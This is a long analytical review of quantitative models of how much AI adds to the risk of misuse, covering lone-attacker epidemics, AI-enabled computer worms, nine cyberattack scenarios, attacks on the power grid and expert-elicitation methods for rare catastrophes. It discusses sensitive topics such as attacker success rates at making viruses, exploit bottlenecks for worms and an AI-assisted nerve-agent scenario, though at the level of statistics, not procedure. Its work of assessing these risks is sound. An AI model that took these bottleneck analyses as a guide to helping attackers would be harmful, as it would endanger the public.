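Since December 2025, researchers have published several models that try to estimate what AI adds to an attack. Insurers' models, which were built to price policies, don't estimate this. One of the new models covers epidemics started by lone attackers, three studies cover cyberattacks, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, by Anterola and colleagues, tries to set thresholds in both fields. This work shows which assumptions matter most within a category of misuse. Its results are much less useful for comparing categories, partly because the best-known death toll estimates are medians, and ranking by expected harm requires means.

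### Epidemics started by lone attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models attacks in which one to five people, not directed by any state or organisation, make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model leaves out larger groups, state programmes and agents that do not spread from person to person, so it covers only part of the biological category.

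The model multiplies six quantities. Four of them give the number of attacks a year: the number of people with a given education and enough money, the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory, the share of those who could also get past practical obstacles such as detection, and the share who would try in a given year. The other two are the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does.

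Righetti compared a baseline with a world in which AI has crossed two thresholds. AI crosses the laboratory threshold if, in a randomised trial, it raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus within three months by 10 percentage points. It crosses the planning threshold if graduates using it write attack plans that expert judges score at 7 out of 9 on average. In an earlier study, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

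The next table gives the inputs for the first four quantities, with an arrow where AI changes them. The last row multiplies the others.

| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could get past practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
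| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks per 1,000 years | 6.0 → 12.1 | 1.6 → 34.3 | 0.5 → 10.4 |

(One of Righetti's tables labels the third row as the share who would be caught. The published totals work only if it is the share who get through.)

With AI, the estimated total rises from 8.1 to 56.8 attacks per 1,000 years. Righetti assumes that one attack in five causes an epidemic, which gives a yearly chance of an epidemic of about 0.16% at baseline and 1.1% with AI. Righetti's simulations, which draw each input from a range, give 0.15% and 1.05%.

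The trial result accounts for about a third of this increase. If AI raised the graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11% and changed nothing else, there would be 23.7 attacks per 1,000 years. Righetti also assumes that AI would help the other two groups, and that more people would try if they expected to succeed. The last assumption doubles the rate of trying outside the PhD group and accounts for 46% of the increase, but no capability test measures whether more people would try.

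The assumption is still reasonable, and leaving it out could badly understate the risk. When Righetti raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10%, the model gave fewer than 10,000 deaths a year. Raising only their attempt rate to one per million gave fewer than 33,000, and raising both gave more than 100,000.

The attempt rate is also the weakest input. Known cases of people who pursued biological agents suggested about 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year, while a comparison with attempts to assassinate US presidents suggested about 0.1. Righetti chose 0.03, with a 90% range from 0.003 to 0.3. Public records may miss most attempts. They show about 0.3 ricin incidents a year in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that the true rate of intent was above 10. If the rates for all three groups are ten times too high, the estimated deaths are also ten times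 too high.

The evidence on whether a released virus would cause an epidemic is almost as weak. Forecasters split into two camps on whether any known virus would spread well enough to cause one. Righetti therefore gave their survey little weight and relied heavily on private conversations with experts, which readers cannot check.

Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed a draft and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic was 0.1% at baseline and 0.6% with AI, somewhat below Righetti's. Because they had already read Righetti's reasoning, their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be. They also differed among themselves, and some of their individual 90% ranges did not overlap.

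### Medians and means

Righetti's headline figures are 2,000 deaths a year at baseline and 14,000 with AI. The report calls them expected deaths, but its captions show that they are medians across simulations. Expected annual harm is an average, which can be several times the median when the tail is heavy.

Suppose three equally plausible sets of assumptions imply 200, 2,000 and 35,000 deaths a year. The median is 2,000, but the average is 12,400. An evaluator should use the average as the expected harm, because there is a one-in-three chance that the true figure is 35,000.

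None of these figures describes a typical year, in which no such epidemic occurs and nobody dies. Righetti's 90% interval for the baseline, 146 to 35,000 deaths, is a range for the long-run yearly average, not for the deaths in any one year.

Righetti's headline figure is 2,000 deaths, but multiplying the point values in the summary table, 0.15% and 2.5 million deaths, gives 3,750. The results differ because 0.15% is a median and 2.5 million is close to a mean. Righetti models severity as a log-normal distribution with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million deaths, which has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million. Multiplying the two medians gives 1,500, which is near the headline figure. The 3,750 figure is therefore neither the median nor the expected harm.

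To get the expected harm, an evaluator needs the mean probability as well. For a log-normal with a known 90% range,

mean = median × e^(s² / 2), where s = ln(upper end / lower end) / 3.29

Righetti's simulated probabilities range from 0.02% to 1.4% at baseline and from 0.15% to 12.75% with AI. If both distributions are roughly log-normal, their means are about 0.35% at baseline and 2.6% with AI. The next table compares the resulting deaths per year.

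| Calculation | Baseline | With AI | AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published medians | 2,000 | 14,000 | 12,000 |
| Median probability × 2.5 million | 3,750 | 26,250 | 22,500 |
| Mean probability × 2.5 million | about 9,000 | about 65,000 | about 56,000 |

The last calculation gives almost five times as many deaths added by AI as the published medians suggest. Righetti values a death at $8.75 million, so the estimate of added harm rises from about $100 billion a year to about $490 billion. Choosing the mean over the median can also change a ranking. A category with 5,000 expected deaths a year would rank above the baseline risk of these epidemics by the median but below it by the mean.

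Subtracting medians can mislead too. Among the six specialists, the median yearly chance of an epidemic tripled with AI, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but the median number of deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. Each median is the middle answer to a separate question and may come from a different person. Means avoid this problem because the difference between two means always equals the mean of the individual differences.

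The main argument for medians is that they are more stable than means. Under the same log-normal approximation, the highest 5% of simulations contribute about half of the mean, so the mean depends heavily on extreme combinations of inputs that Righetti chose by judgement. Evaluators who rank by expected harm still need the mean, but they should publish the median beside it and show how much of the mean comes from the most extreme results.

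They should also test the upper limit on severity. In Righetti's guidance to reviewers, cutting the severity curve off at 10 million deaths lowers its mean from 2.7 million to 1.7 million, although only 5% of the curve lies beyond that point. Most of the severity estimates that Righetti compared averaged between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but excluding natural epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowered those averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

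In Righetti's worst scenario, where AI or other tools help attackers identify more dangerous viruses, median deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. This increase also comes mainly from severity, because Righetti raises the assumed death toll of an epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million, while the yearly chance of one rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%.

### Small trials as inputs

A model of this kind needs a success rate for attackers with AI and another for attackers without it. In biology, Anterola and colleagues found too little public evidence for a threshold. A trial can help to supply the two success rates, but a small trial leaves them very uncertain.

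Suppose 10 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task with AI help and 2 succeed. The observed success rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. If none succeeded, the interval would still extend to 31%, so a trial in which every novice fails does not show that a model is safe.

The uncertainty carries over to the estimated harm. If there is one attempt every ten years and a success kills 50,000 people, expected deaths are 1,000 a year at the observed rate, about 125 at the lower end of the interval and about 2,800 at the upper end. A category that causes 500 deaths a year could therefore rank above or below this one.

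Estimating marginal risk also requires a comparison group. If 2 of 10 novices succeed with AI and none of 10 others succeeds without it, AI seems to have raised the success rate by 20 percentage points. But if 2 of the 20 participants would have succeeded even without AI, there is a 24% chance that random assignment put both of them in the AI group.

Righetti's laboratory threshold specifies a trial with 100 participants, which is better but still small when success is rare. With 50 people in each group, one success without AI and six with it would be a 10-point increase. The confidence interval for the AI group's success rate would run from 5% to 24%. If AI made no difference and seven people would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would put six or more of them in the AI group about 6% of the time.

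A larger trial would not remove the differences between participants and attackers. Righetti's participants would have an equipped laboratory, up to $100,000 to spend and a payment for succeeding. Attackers must work in secret, and many give up. Righetti estimates that about a third of those who put in a month of effort would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. The trial could therefore overstate the average attacker's success and understate that of the few who persist for more than three months.

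### Computer worms

Cyber models have more past attacks to draw on. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) covers worms, which are programs that spread by themselves between computers, and counts only those that encrypt or destroy data on many machines. Its threshold is met if a study shows that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write "elite exploits" within three months. Elite exploits are attack tools that work against widely used software without any mistake by the victim.

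Halstead and Righetti consider such exploits the main bottleneck. Between 1998 and 2005, when security was weaker, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or even millions of computers. More recent major worms have come from states. WannaCry and NotPetya both appeared within two months of a 2017 leak of exploits from the US National Security Agency, which suggests that the rest of the work was comparatively easy.

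The model sorts attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, it multiplies the chance that its members are capable of an attack by the chance that at least one of them is willing. It then combines the five results:

P(at least one attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

If the five probabilities were 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 10%, the result would be 19.5%. Adding them would give 21%, because it would double-count years in which two classes attack. Multiplying the 19.5% by the damage from an attack gives the expected damage.

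Halstead and Righetti found that crossing the threshold would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in damage. This estimate covers only the first major attack, because a first attack could lead to better defences or inspire imitators, and it leaves out any help AI gives defenders. When survey respondents directly estimated the total damage from all such worms, their median estimates rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. Their median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled.

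The survey relied on a small group of people who were easy to recruit. Thirteen superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts answered in the first round, and only four of the experts returned for the second. Respondents disagreed most about how willing states are to release a worm and how capable the middle categories of attacker are.

Halstead and Righetti themselves estimated the damage from a worst-case version of the 2017 worms, and their methods gave very different answers. Extending WannaCry's early growth for 13 more hours gives 444 million infected computers and $3.9 trillion of damage. Scaling up NotPetya's reported harm to Ukraine's economy gives $408 billion, and counting the cost of replacing destroyed computers gives $25 billion. Scenarios from Lloyd's range from $85 billion to $193 billion.

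They discount the highest figures because a worm spreads more slowly as it runs out of targets, and because a company that has already shut down loses little more when its remaining computers fail. They estimate that a worm today would cause $10 billion to $150 billion in damage. A 10-percentage-point rise in the yearly chance of an attack would therefore add $1 billion to $15 billion to expected annual damage. Even the damage from past worms is disputed. Halstead and Righetti put WannaCry's at about $1 billion, a quarter of the figure in section six.

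The model may also understate the risk from large classes, because it treats all members of a class as equally capable. Halstead and Righetti estimate that there are 10,000 to 100,000 moderately skilled lone hackers. If there are 100,000, AI makes a quarter of them capable, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being willing in a given year, then at least one of the 100,000 is almost certain to be willing. Multiplying capability by willingness therefore gives about a 25% chance of an attack. But 25,000 of the hackers would be capable, and an average of 2.5 of those would be willing each year, which gives a 92% chance of at least one attack. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate parameter for the number of attackers might have been better.

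The forecasts of when AI would cross the threshold went out of date quickly. The median expert expected it in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Most respondents answered in 2025, when models were good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos was much better at exploiting them in 2026, and Halstead and Righetti now call both forecasts conservative. When they published, they did not think AI had crossed the threshold, because no version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards was publicly available. But they could not rule out that an equally capable open-weight model without safeguards would cross it. OpenAI's finding in August that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" cyber level makes both forecasts look even less plausible.

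The damage estimate does not depend on those dates, because it assumes that AI has already crossed the threshold. It also assumes that anyone can download the model and use it without safeguards. The median respondents thought the risk would be lower if the developer kept the model on its own servers with safeguards, or if defenders got access four months early, but respondents disagreed widely about how much lower.

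### Nine cyber scenarios

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the methodology paper from section two to nine kinds of cyberattack. They worked in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the whole field.
2. Model each scenario with four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage from a success.
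3. Estimate the factors with little or no use of AI.
4. Choose measurable signs of AI capability, in this case scores on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench.
5. Estimate how each factor changes as the scores rise.
6. Run simulations to combine the estimates.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems at the time increased the expected damage. The expected damage rose substantially again when AI was assumed to reliably complete every task in both sets. All four factors contributed to the increases, and neither weak nor strong attackers consistently benefited more from AI.

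These findings are more useful for deciding what to study than for ranking threats. A count of seven in nine treats a scenario that adds $1 million of damage the same as one that adds $1 billion. Murray and colleagues publish detailed estimates but advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, because the methods are so new.

The fifth step is the weakest, since nobody has observed how a higher benchmark score changes the number or success of real attacks. Nine human experts estimated these changes for one scenario. To produce estimates at scale, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The models' probability estimates were close to the humans', but their estimates for quantities such as the number of attackers often showed much smaller increases. The models' estimates also expressed less uncertainty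 than the humans', especially about more capable AI, so their intervals may be too narrow.

Errors in the four factors also multiply, as they do in section five's event table. If each factor could be three times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of about nine when the errors are independent, and by a factor of 81 when they are all in the same direction. This could well happen if the experts share a mistaken view of how useful AI is to criminals.

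Anterola and colleagues could base their provisional cyber estimate on the cybercrime baseline from section four, but no such baseline exists for biological attacks. Even the cybercrime baseline is so uncertain that a 1% increase in it could be between $1 billion and $10 billion a year.

### The power grid

Another approach is to start from a given loss and work out what could cause it. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (July 2026) does this for an attack that costs $100 billion. It concludes that about 100 million people would have to lose power for roughly a week, which is roughly 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

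That amounts to 700 million person-days without power, at about $143 each. By comparison, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid cut off about 230,000 people for up to six hours, or at most 58,000 person-days. That gap is far too large to extrapolate across with a fitted tail. If the tail index were 1, an event 10,000 times as disruptive would be 10,000 times as rare, but with an index of 0.5 it would be only 100 times as rare. A handful of recorded attacks is too few to determine which index is closer to the truth. Clauset and Woodard extrapolated only about fivefold, using data on nearly a thousand attacks.

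GovAI examined two ways of causing such a blackout and found no single technical bottleneck in either. The main constraint is coordinating many different skills in attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets. Testing one hacking skill would therefore reveal little about this threat, though testing exploit writing is directly relevant to worms.

GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for separate, costly safeguards. An AI system that let low-skilled attackers cause such a blackout would probably pose more serious risks in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to cause one, but fear of retaliation deters them outside an active conflict. Attacks that cause $10 billion in damage look considerably easier, and GovAI suggests that they may make better thresholds. This conclusion helps evaluators choose which events to model but does not give a yearly rate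 for those events.

### Which results an evaluator can compare

| Model and date | What the figure measures | Result | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, December 2025 | Yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker | 0.15% at baseline; 1.05% with AI | 0.02–1.4%; 0.15–12.75% |
| Righetti, December 2025 | Deaths a year (median of simulations) | 2,000; 14,000 | 146–35,000; 1,200–305,000 |
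| Reviewers of Righetti, March–April 2025 | Deaths a year (median answers) | 2,000; 8,000 | 100–68,000; 550–250,000 |
| Halstead and Righetti, July 2026 | Damage a year that AI adds through the first major worm attack | $1–10 billion | Wider than the range of results |
| Murray and colleagues, December 2025 | Economic damage a year in nine cyber scenarios | Higher with AI in seven | Differs by scenario |
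| GovAI, July 2026 | Disruption needed for a $100 billion loss | 100 million people without power for about a week | Not applicable; describes the size of an event |
| Anterola and colleagues, July 2026 | Thresholds for the harm AI adds | Provisional for cyber; none for biology | Not applicable to biology |

Comparisons within a single model are the most reliable. Righetti's two scenarios use the same definitions and mostly the same inputs, so many errors affect both scenarios and partly cancel in their ratio. Comparing Righetti's estimates with the reviewers' is also fair, since they estimated the same quantities.

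Threats should not be ranked by comparing ratios from different models. Median deaths rise sevenfold in Righetti's model, while direct estimates of worm damage rise two- to fivefold, but a larger multiple of a small baseline can still be less harm. The nine scenarios and the worm model also overlap, so adding their results could count the same attacks twice.

Comparing the epidemic and worm estimates requires several adjustments. Righetti's epidemic estimate counts only deaths, while Halstead and Righetti's worm estimate counts only economic damage from the first major attack. The epidemic estimate also assumes no further safeguards, and the worm estimate assumes an open-weight model. At Righetti's value per death, AI adds about $105 billion a year in harm from epidemics, at least ten times the damage it adds through worms. Epidemics would remain the larger harm unless a death were valued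 at about $830,000 or less.

The likelihood that AI crosses each threshold could more easily reverse the ranking. Suppose attackers already have an AI that meets the worm threshold, which adds $10 billion a year in harm. Epidemics then rank higher only if there is more than about a 10% chance that attackers will have an AI that meets both of Righetti's thresholds during the year. If the worm figure is $1 billion, the chance only has to exceed 1%. With the mean-based estimate of $490 billion for epidemics, these break-even chances fall to about 2% and 0.2%.

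## Using expert judgement where the record is empty

The epidemic and worm models depend on numbers that nobody has measured, such as how many people would try to start an epidemic in a given year. Evaluators can estimate these numbers through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from experts and combining them. A careful procedure prevents some common errors, such as experts answering different questions or deferring to a senior colleague. But it can't give experts knowledge they lack, and they have had few chances to test their judgement against real attacks.

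### What to ask

If an evaluator asks how likely an AI-assisted biological attack is, one expert may picture a contaminated restaurant and another a pandemic. A better question would include the details from the specification in section two: in 10,000 years like 2027, how many times would novices release a known pathogen and kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, if the AI model is public and its full safeguards are on? The experts then answer again for a world with only the tools of 2021. Many people find it easier to choose between 1 and 10 events in 10,000 years than between 0.01% and 0.1%.

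Frequency and severity need separate questions because, as in section one's example, very different threats can have the same expected annual harm.

For severity, experts should give quantiles instead of one number. Suppose an expert sees a 5% chance that an attack kills fewer than 50 people, a 50% chance that it kills more than 1,000, and a 5% chance that it kills more than 20,000. If asked for a single best guess, the expert would probably say 1,000. If the distribution is log-normal, the formula in section seven gives a mean of about 5,250.

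Much of the expected harm may lie beyond the highest quantile, so the evaluator should also ask about the far tail directly. If the same expert gives a 1% chance of more than a million deaths, that chance alone contributes at least 10,000 expected deaths per attack. The log-normal curve has a mean of only 5,250, so it would badly misrepresent what the expert believes.

When the same experts estimate both frequency and severity, the evaluator should multiply each expert's frequency by their mean severity before averaging across experts. Suppose one expert expects 100,000 deaths from an attack with a 1% yearly chance, and another expects 1,000 deaths from an attack with a 0.01% yearly chance. Their expected harms are 1,000 and 0.1 deaths a year, which average about 500. Averaging the frequencies and severities separately and then multiplying gives only about 255, because it ignores that the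 expert who thinks attacks are more likely also thinks they are deadlier.

### Independent answers, discussion and scoring

Experts should write down their first estimates alone. Once a respected colleague has said "one in a thousand", the others tend to stay close to that figure, and ten estimates may then contain little more information than one. The reviewers of the epidemic model, for instance, read the reasoning behind it before giving their own estimates.

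The evaluator then shows everyone all the answers and reasons, without names. Discussion is most useful for finding out why answers differ. An expert who gave 5% may have counted hoaxes, in which case the question needs rewording. Or the expert may know of a route to an attack that nobody else had considered, in which case the others should probably raise their estimates. Afterwards, everyone revises their answers in private. The evaluator should keep the original and revised answers, because answers that converge without any new argument may only reflect social pressure.

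Scoring experts requires questions whose answers the evaluator knows and the experts do not, such as the number of ransomware attacks reported last quarter. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a widely used method that gives more weight to experts who do well on such questions. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the true answer only 4 times out of 10 is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 7,000 such tests. A score of 7 out of 10 is much weaker evidence of overconfidence, because a well-calibrated expert would score 7 or lower about 7% of the time.

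Experts who forecast ordinary events well may not judge catastrophes well, and their catastrophe forecasts are nearly impossible to score. To find out whether an expert's 1% forecasts should have been 0.1%, an evaluator would need about 300 of them, and no expert on bioterrorism will ever have that many to check. The chance that none of the 300 events happens is 5% if the forecasts are right and 74% if the true figure is 0.1%.

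### The 2026 Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and revise over several rounds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries, in three rounds between September and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The researchers required participants to have at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions, but did not select them for forecasting skill.

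The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each of these risks, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy.

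Under "business as usual", in which companies and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. The next table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity.

| Risk | Experts rating it | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
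| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Centralization of power | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Three of the 24 risks concern deliberate misuse: weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams; and disinformation, surveillance and influence. Only weapons and cyberattacks reached the top five. In a second scenario, with practical and cost-effective safeguards, the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks fell to 12%, and the chances for the other two misuse risks were between 5% and 10%. All the experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, and disinformation came third, chosen by 22.1%. Fraud was outside the top five in this ranking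 too.

MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research group's own summary, describes a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" under most established risk frameworks. That may be a good reason to act, but because 18 of the 24 risks cross this threshold, it does little to rank them.

### Can the Delphi results rank misuse threats?

The most general problem is that the categories are too wide. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes malware, autonomous weapons, CBRN weapons and high-yield explosives, so the study cannot help settle whether AI companies should prioritise biological attacks over bombings. The category also overlaps with "dangerous capabilities". Saeri and colleagues accept that an AI model helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

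A narrower model gives some idea of what the Delphi experts' 21% might include. With AI past both of Righetti's thresholds, the chance that lone attackers start an epidemic is 1.05% per year, or about 5% over five years. On Righetti's severity curve, half of those epidemics would kill more than a million people, so the five-year chance of one that deadly is about 2.6%. The other 18 percentage points would have to come from states, larger groups, autonomous weapons, very costly cyberattacks or other sources. The two estimates are compatible, but the Delphi results don't show how the experts divided the total.

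The levels of harm are also very wide. The second-highest level, "severe", runs from 100 deaths to a million, so it includes both the attacks of 11 September 2001 and an epidemic 300 times as deadly. The top level has no upper limit. If two risks each have a 20% chance of catastrophe, the study would give them the same probability, even if one catastrophe would kill 2 million people and the other 200 million. The expected deaths would be 400,000 for the first risk and 40 million for the second.

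The mean severity score hides even larger differences because it treats the five levels as equally spaced. A risk certain to cause "substantial" harm, defined as 1 to 99 deaths, scores 3. A risk with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm also scores 3, although its expected death toll is at least 500,000.

The severity scale covers both deaths and financial losses. According to MIT FutureTech's page of severity data, where a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that any of those harms reached. A loss of $100 billion therefore counts the same as a million deaths, an exchange rate of $100,000 per death. The two state laws in section two imply $20 million per death, which is 200 times as much. The scale's lower rate makes it much easier for a mainly financial risk to count as catastrophic.

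The financial scale also has a gap. Saeri and colleagues raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after testing the survey on six experts, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits no level. If AI increased cybercrime by 2%, it would add about $10 billion a year to the baseline in section four, or $50 billion over the five years. The survey question asks how likely each level of harm is "to occur" from a risk, but doesn't specify whether that means harm from a single event or the five-year total. For fraud, the choice between them could change the answer.

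The intervals in the table leave much of the order undecided. The chance of catastrophe is 3 points higher for weapons and cyberattacks than for centralization of power, but the standard error of that difference is about 4.5 points if the two panels are treated as independent. The 8-point gap between weapons and false information is about twice its standard error, so that part of the order is better supported. Section nine explains how to calculate intervals for the ranks. The intervals in the table reflect only which experts happened to take part, so they would be just as narrow if the whole panel shared the same mistake.

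A different group of experts rated each risk, so differences between the ratings may partly reflect differences between the groups. People who specialize in a danger may be unusually worried about it, though overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns of all the experts and only twentieth by severity among those who said they knew the subject. A future study could check for differences between the groups by asking a random subset of experts to rate every risk.

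### Checking the whole set of probabilities

An estimate that looks reasonable alone may look less reasonable beside the others. If the 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. Adding the other six at 5% each would raise it to 89%. If the risks overlapped completely, so that one disaster counted under every heading, the chance would be only 21.5%, the highest estimate for any single risk.

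The researchers did not ask for this overall chance. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports their warning that the categories overlap and that the figures should not be combined. A single combined figure would mislead because the overall chance could be anywhere from 21.5% to 89%. But anyone who accepts the panel's individual averages has to accept at least a 21.5% chance of some AI catastrophe within five years.

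The expected number of risks that turn catastrophic is the sum of their probabilities, however much the risks overlap. That sum is at least 18 × 10% + 6 × 5%, or 2.1. An expert who finds this implausibly high should lower some of the individual answers. Evaluators can also check for consistency by asking in the survey for the overall chance of an AI catastrophe. Someone who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks but a 15% chance of any AI catastrophe has made a mistake, and the evaluator can ask which answer to change.

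*These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, by Burnham, quotes Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, describing the results as what experts think is "worth paying attention to now". The study is more useful for identifying those risks than for supplying probabilities for a catastrophe model.

### Three ways to average

Suppose three experts estimate the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 50,000 people. They answer 0.01%, 0.1% and 5%.

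| Method | Combined chance | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle answer) | 0.1% | 50 |
| Geometric mean (the cube root of the three multiplied together) | 0.17% | 85 |
| Arithmetic mean (the sum divided by three) | 1.7% | 850 |

Another category with 500 expected deaths a year would rank above this one under the first two methods and below it under the third.

As in section seven, the case for the arithmetic mean is that it gives the correct expected harm if one of the experts is right and the evaluator can't tell which. Its weakness is that the highest answer contributes 98% of the total, so if the expert who gave it misread the question, the result is almost entirely an error.

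The median protects against this. If the third expert had said 50% instead of 5%, the median would still be 0.1%. This is useful when some experts may be careless or may exaggerate to attract money to their field. But taking the median also discards a well-founded warning from a minority, however serious.

The geometric mean works well for combining estimates from experts who all see roughly the same evidence and are each wrong by some factor. An estimate ten times too high then cancels one ten times too low, whereas the high one dominates an arithmetic mean. But a single estimate of zero makes the result zero, so evaluators should ask experts for a small positive number instead.

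The choice between the arithmetic and geometric mean depends on why the experts disagree, which is another reason for them to discuss their estimates before averaging. If they still hold different theories of how attackers behave after the discussion, the arithmetic mean is better for ranking threats by expected harm. If they share a theory and differ only in rough guesses at the same quantity, the geometric mean is reasonable. Either way, the evaluator should publish the individual answers so that readers can see whether the ranking depends on one person.

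Saeri and colleagues report arithmetic means from their Delphi study. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks could come from 84 experts who all said 21%, or from 18 who said 98% and 66 who said zero. The actual answers fall somewhere between these extremes, but Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply over how much probability to give to catastrophe. For several risks, the median answer may well be below the mean.

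### How accurate have forecasts of rare attacks been?

In 2005 Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, published a survey of 85 experts on national security and weapons proliferation. Their combined answers implied a chance of about 50% that a CBRN attack would occur somewhere in the world within five years, and about 70% within ten. Fairly moderate estimates for each kind of attack can produce a total this high. For example, if four kinds of attack are independent and each has a 16% chance, the chance of at least one is about 50%.

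By 2010 there had been no nuclear or radiological attack and no biological attack with mass casualties, but insurgents in Iraq had set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. The gas made hundreds of people ill, although the explosions seem to have caused most of the deaths. So whether the forecast came true depends on whether those bombs count as chemical attacks, which a precise question would have settled in advance.

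One missed forecast is weak evidence against the experts. Five years without an attack favour a forecast of 5% over a forecast of 50% by only 1.9 to 1. Twenty years without an attack are stronger evidence, because there would be only a 6% chance of that if the chance of an attack were 50% in every five-year period. But Syrian government forces killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus in 2013, so if a survey had counted attacks by states, the event it asked about would have happened within the decade.

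Other evidence suggests that specialists' probabilities tend to be high. Saeri and colleagues note that experts in a field often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, far below the Delphi figures, but they set the threshold at 800 million deaths instead of one million. If deaths followed a power law with a tail index of 0.6, a 21% chance of more than a million deaths would imply about a 0.4% chance of more than 800 million. With an index of 1.1, it would imply about 0.01%. The different thresholds could therefore explain most of the gap.

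Forecasters have also given estimates that were too low, especially about AI itself. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Respondents to the worm survey likewise expected AI to become dangerously capable at hacking years later than now seems plausible.

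These cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that the same panel could overestimate how often people attack and underestimate what AI will let them do. An evaluator should therefore keep and score the two estimates separately. Evaluators can score forecasts about AI capabilities within a year or two, unlike forecasts of mass-casualty attacks.

### Dark speculation

All these methods require somebody to have thought of the event first. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, focus more on disasters nobody has imagined yet. They warn against what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to treat the worst event on record as the worst that could happen.

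One approach starts from an exercise that the US Treasury sets for insurers. One year the exercise described a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with 100 pounds of TNT, a stated amount of radioactive caesium and a light wind from the south-west. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers, but not how likely the attack was.

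Carpenter and colleagues would also ask for a probability, and would repeat the exercise regularly. In each round, one group writes a detailed catastrophe scenario. A separate group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, estimates the scenario's yearly probability and losses. The organisers add the result to the expected losses from past events, then publish the scenario and the new total.

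For example, suppose recorded attacks cause 20 deaths a year, and the writers produce three new scenarios (the numbers are invented).

| Scenario | Yearly chance | Deaths | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |
| B | 0.05% | 20,000 | 10 |
| C | 0.01% | 1 million | 100 |

The estimate rises from 20 deaths a year to 131. The scenarios can also help identify safeguards, because a good one includes a point where somebody could have stopped the attack. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. An early warning from the AI company could have prompted a search of laboratories.

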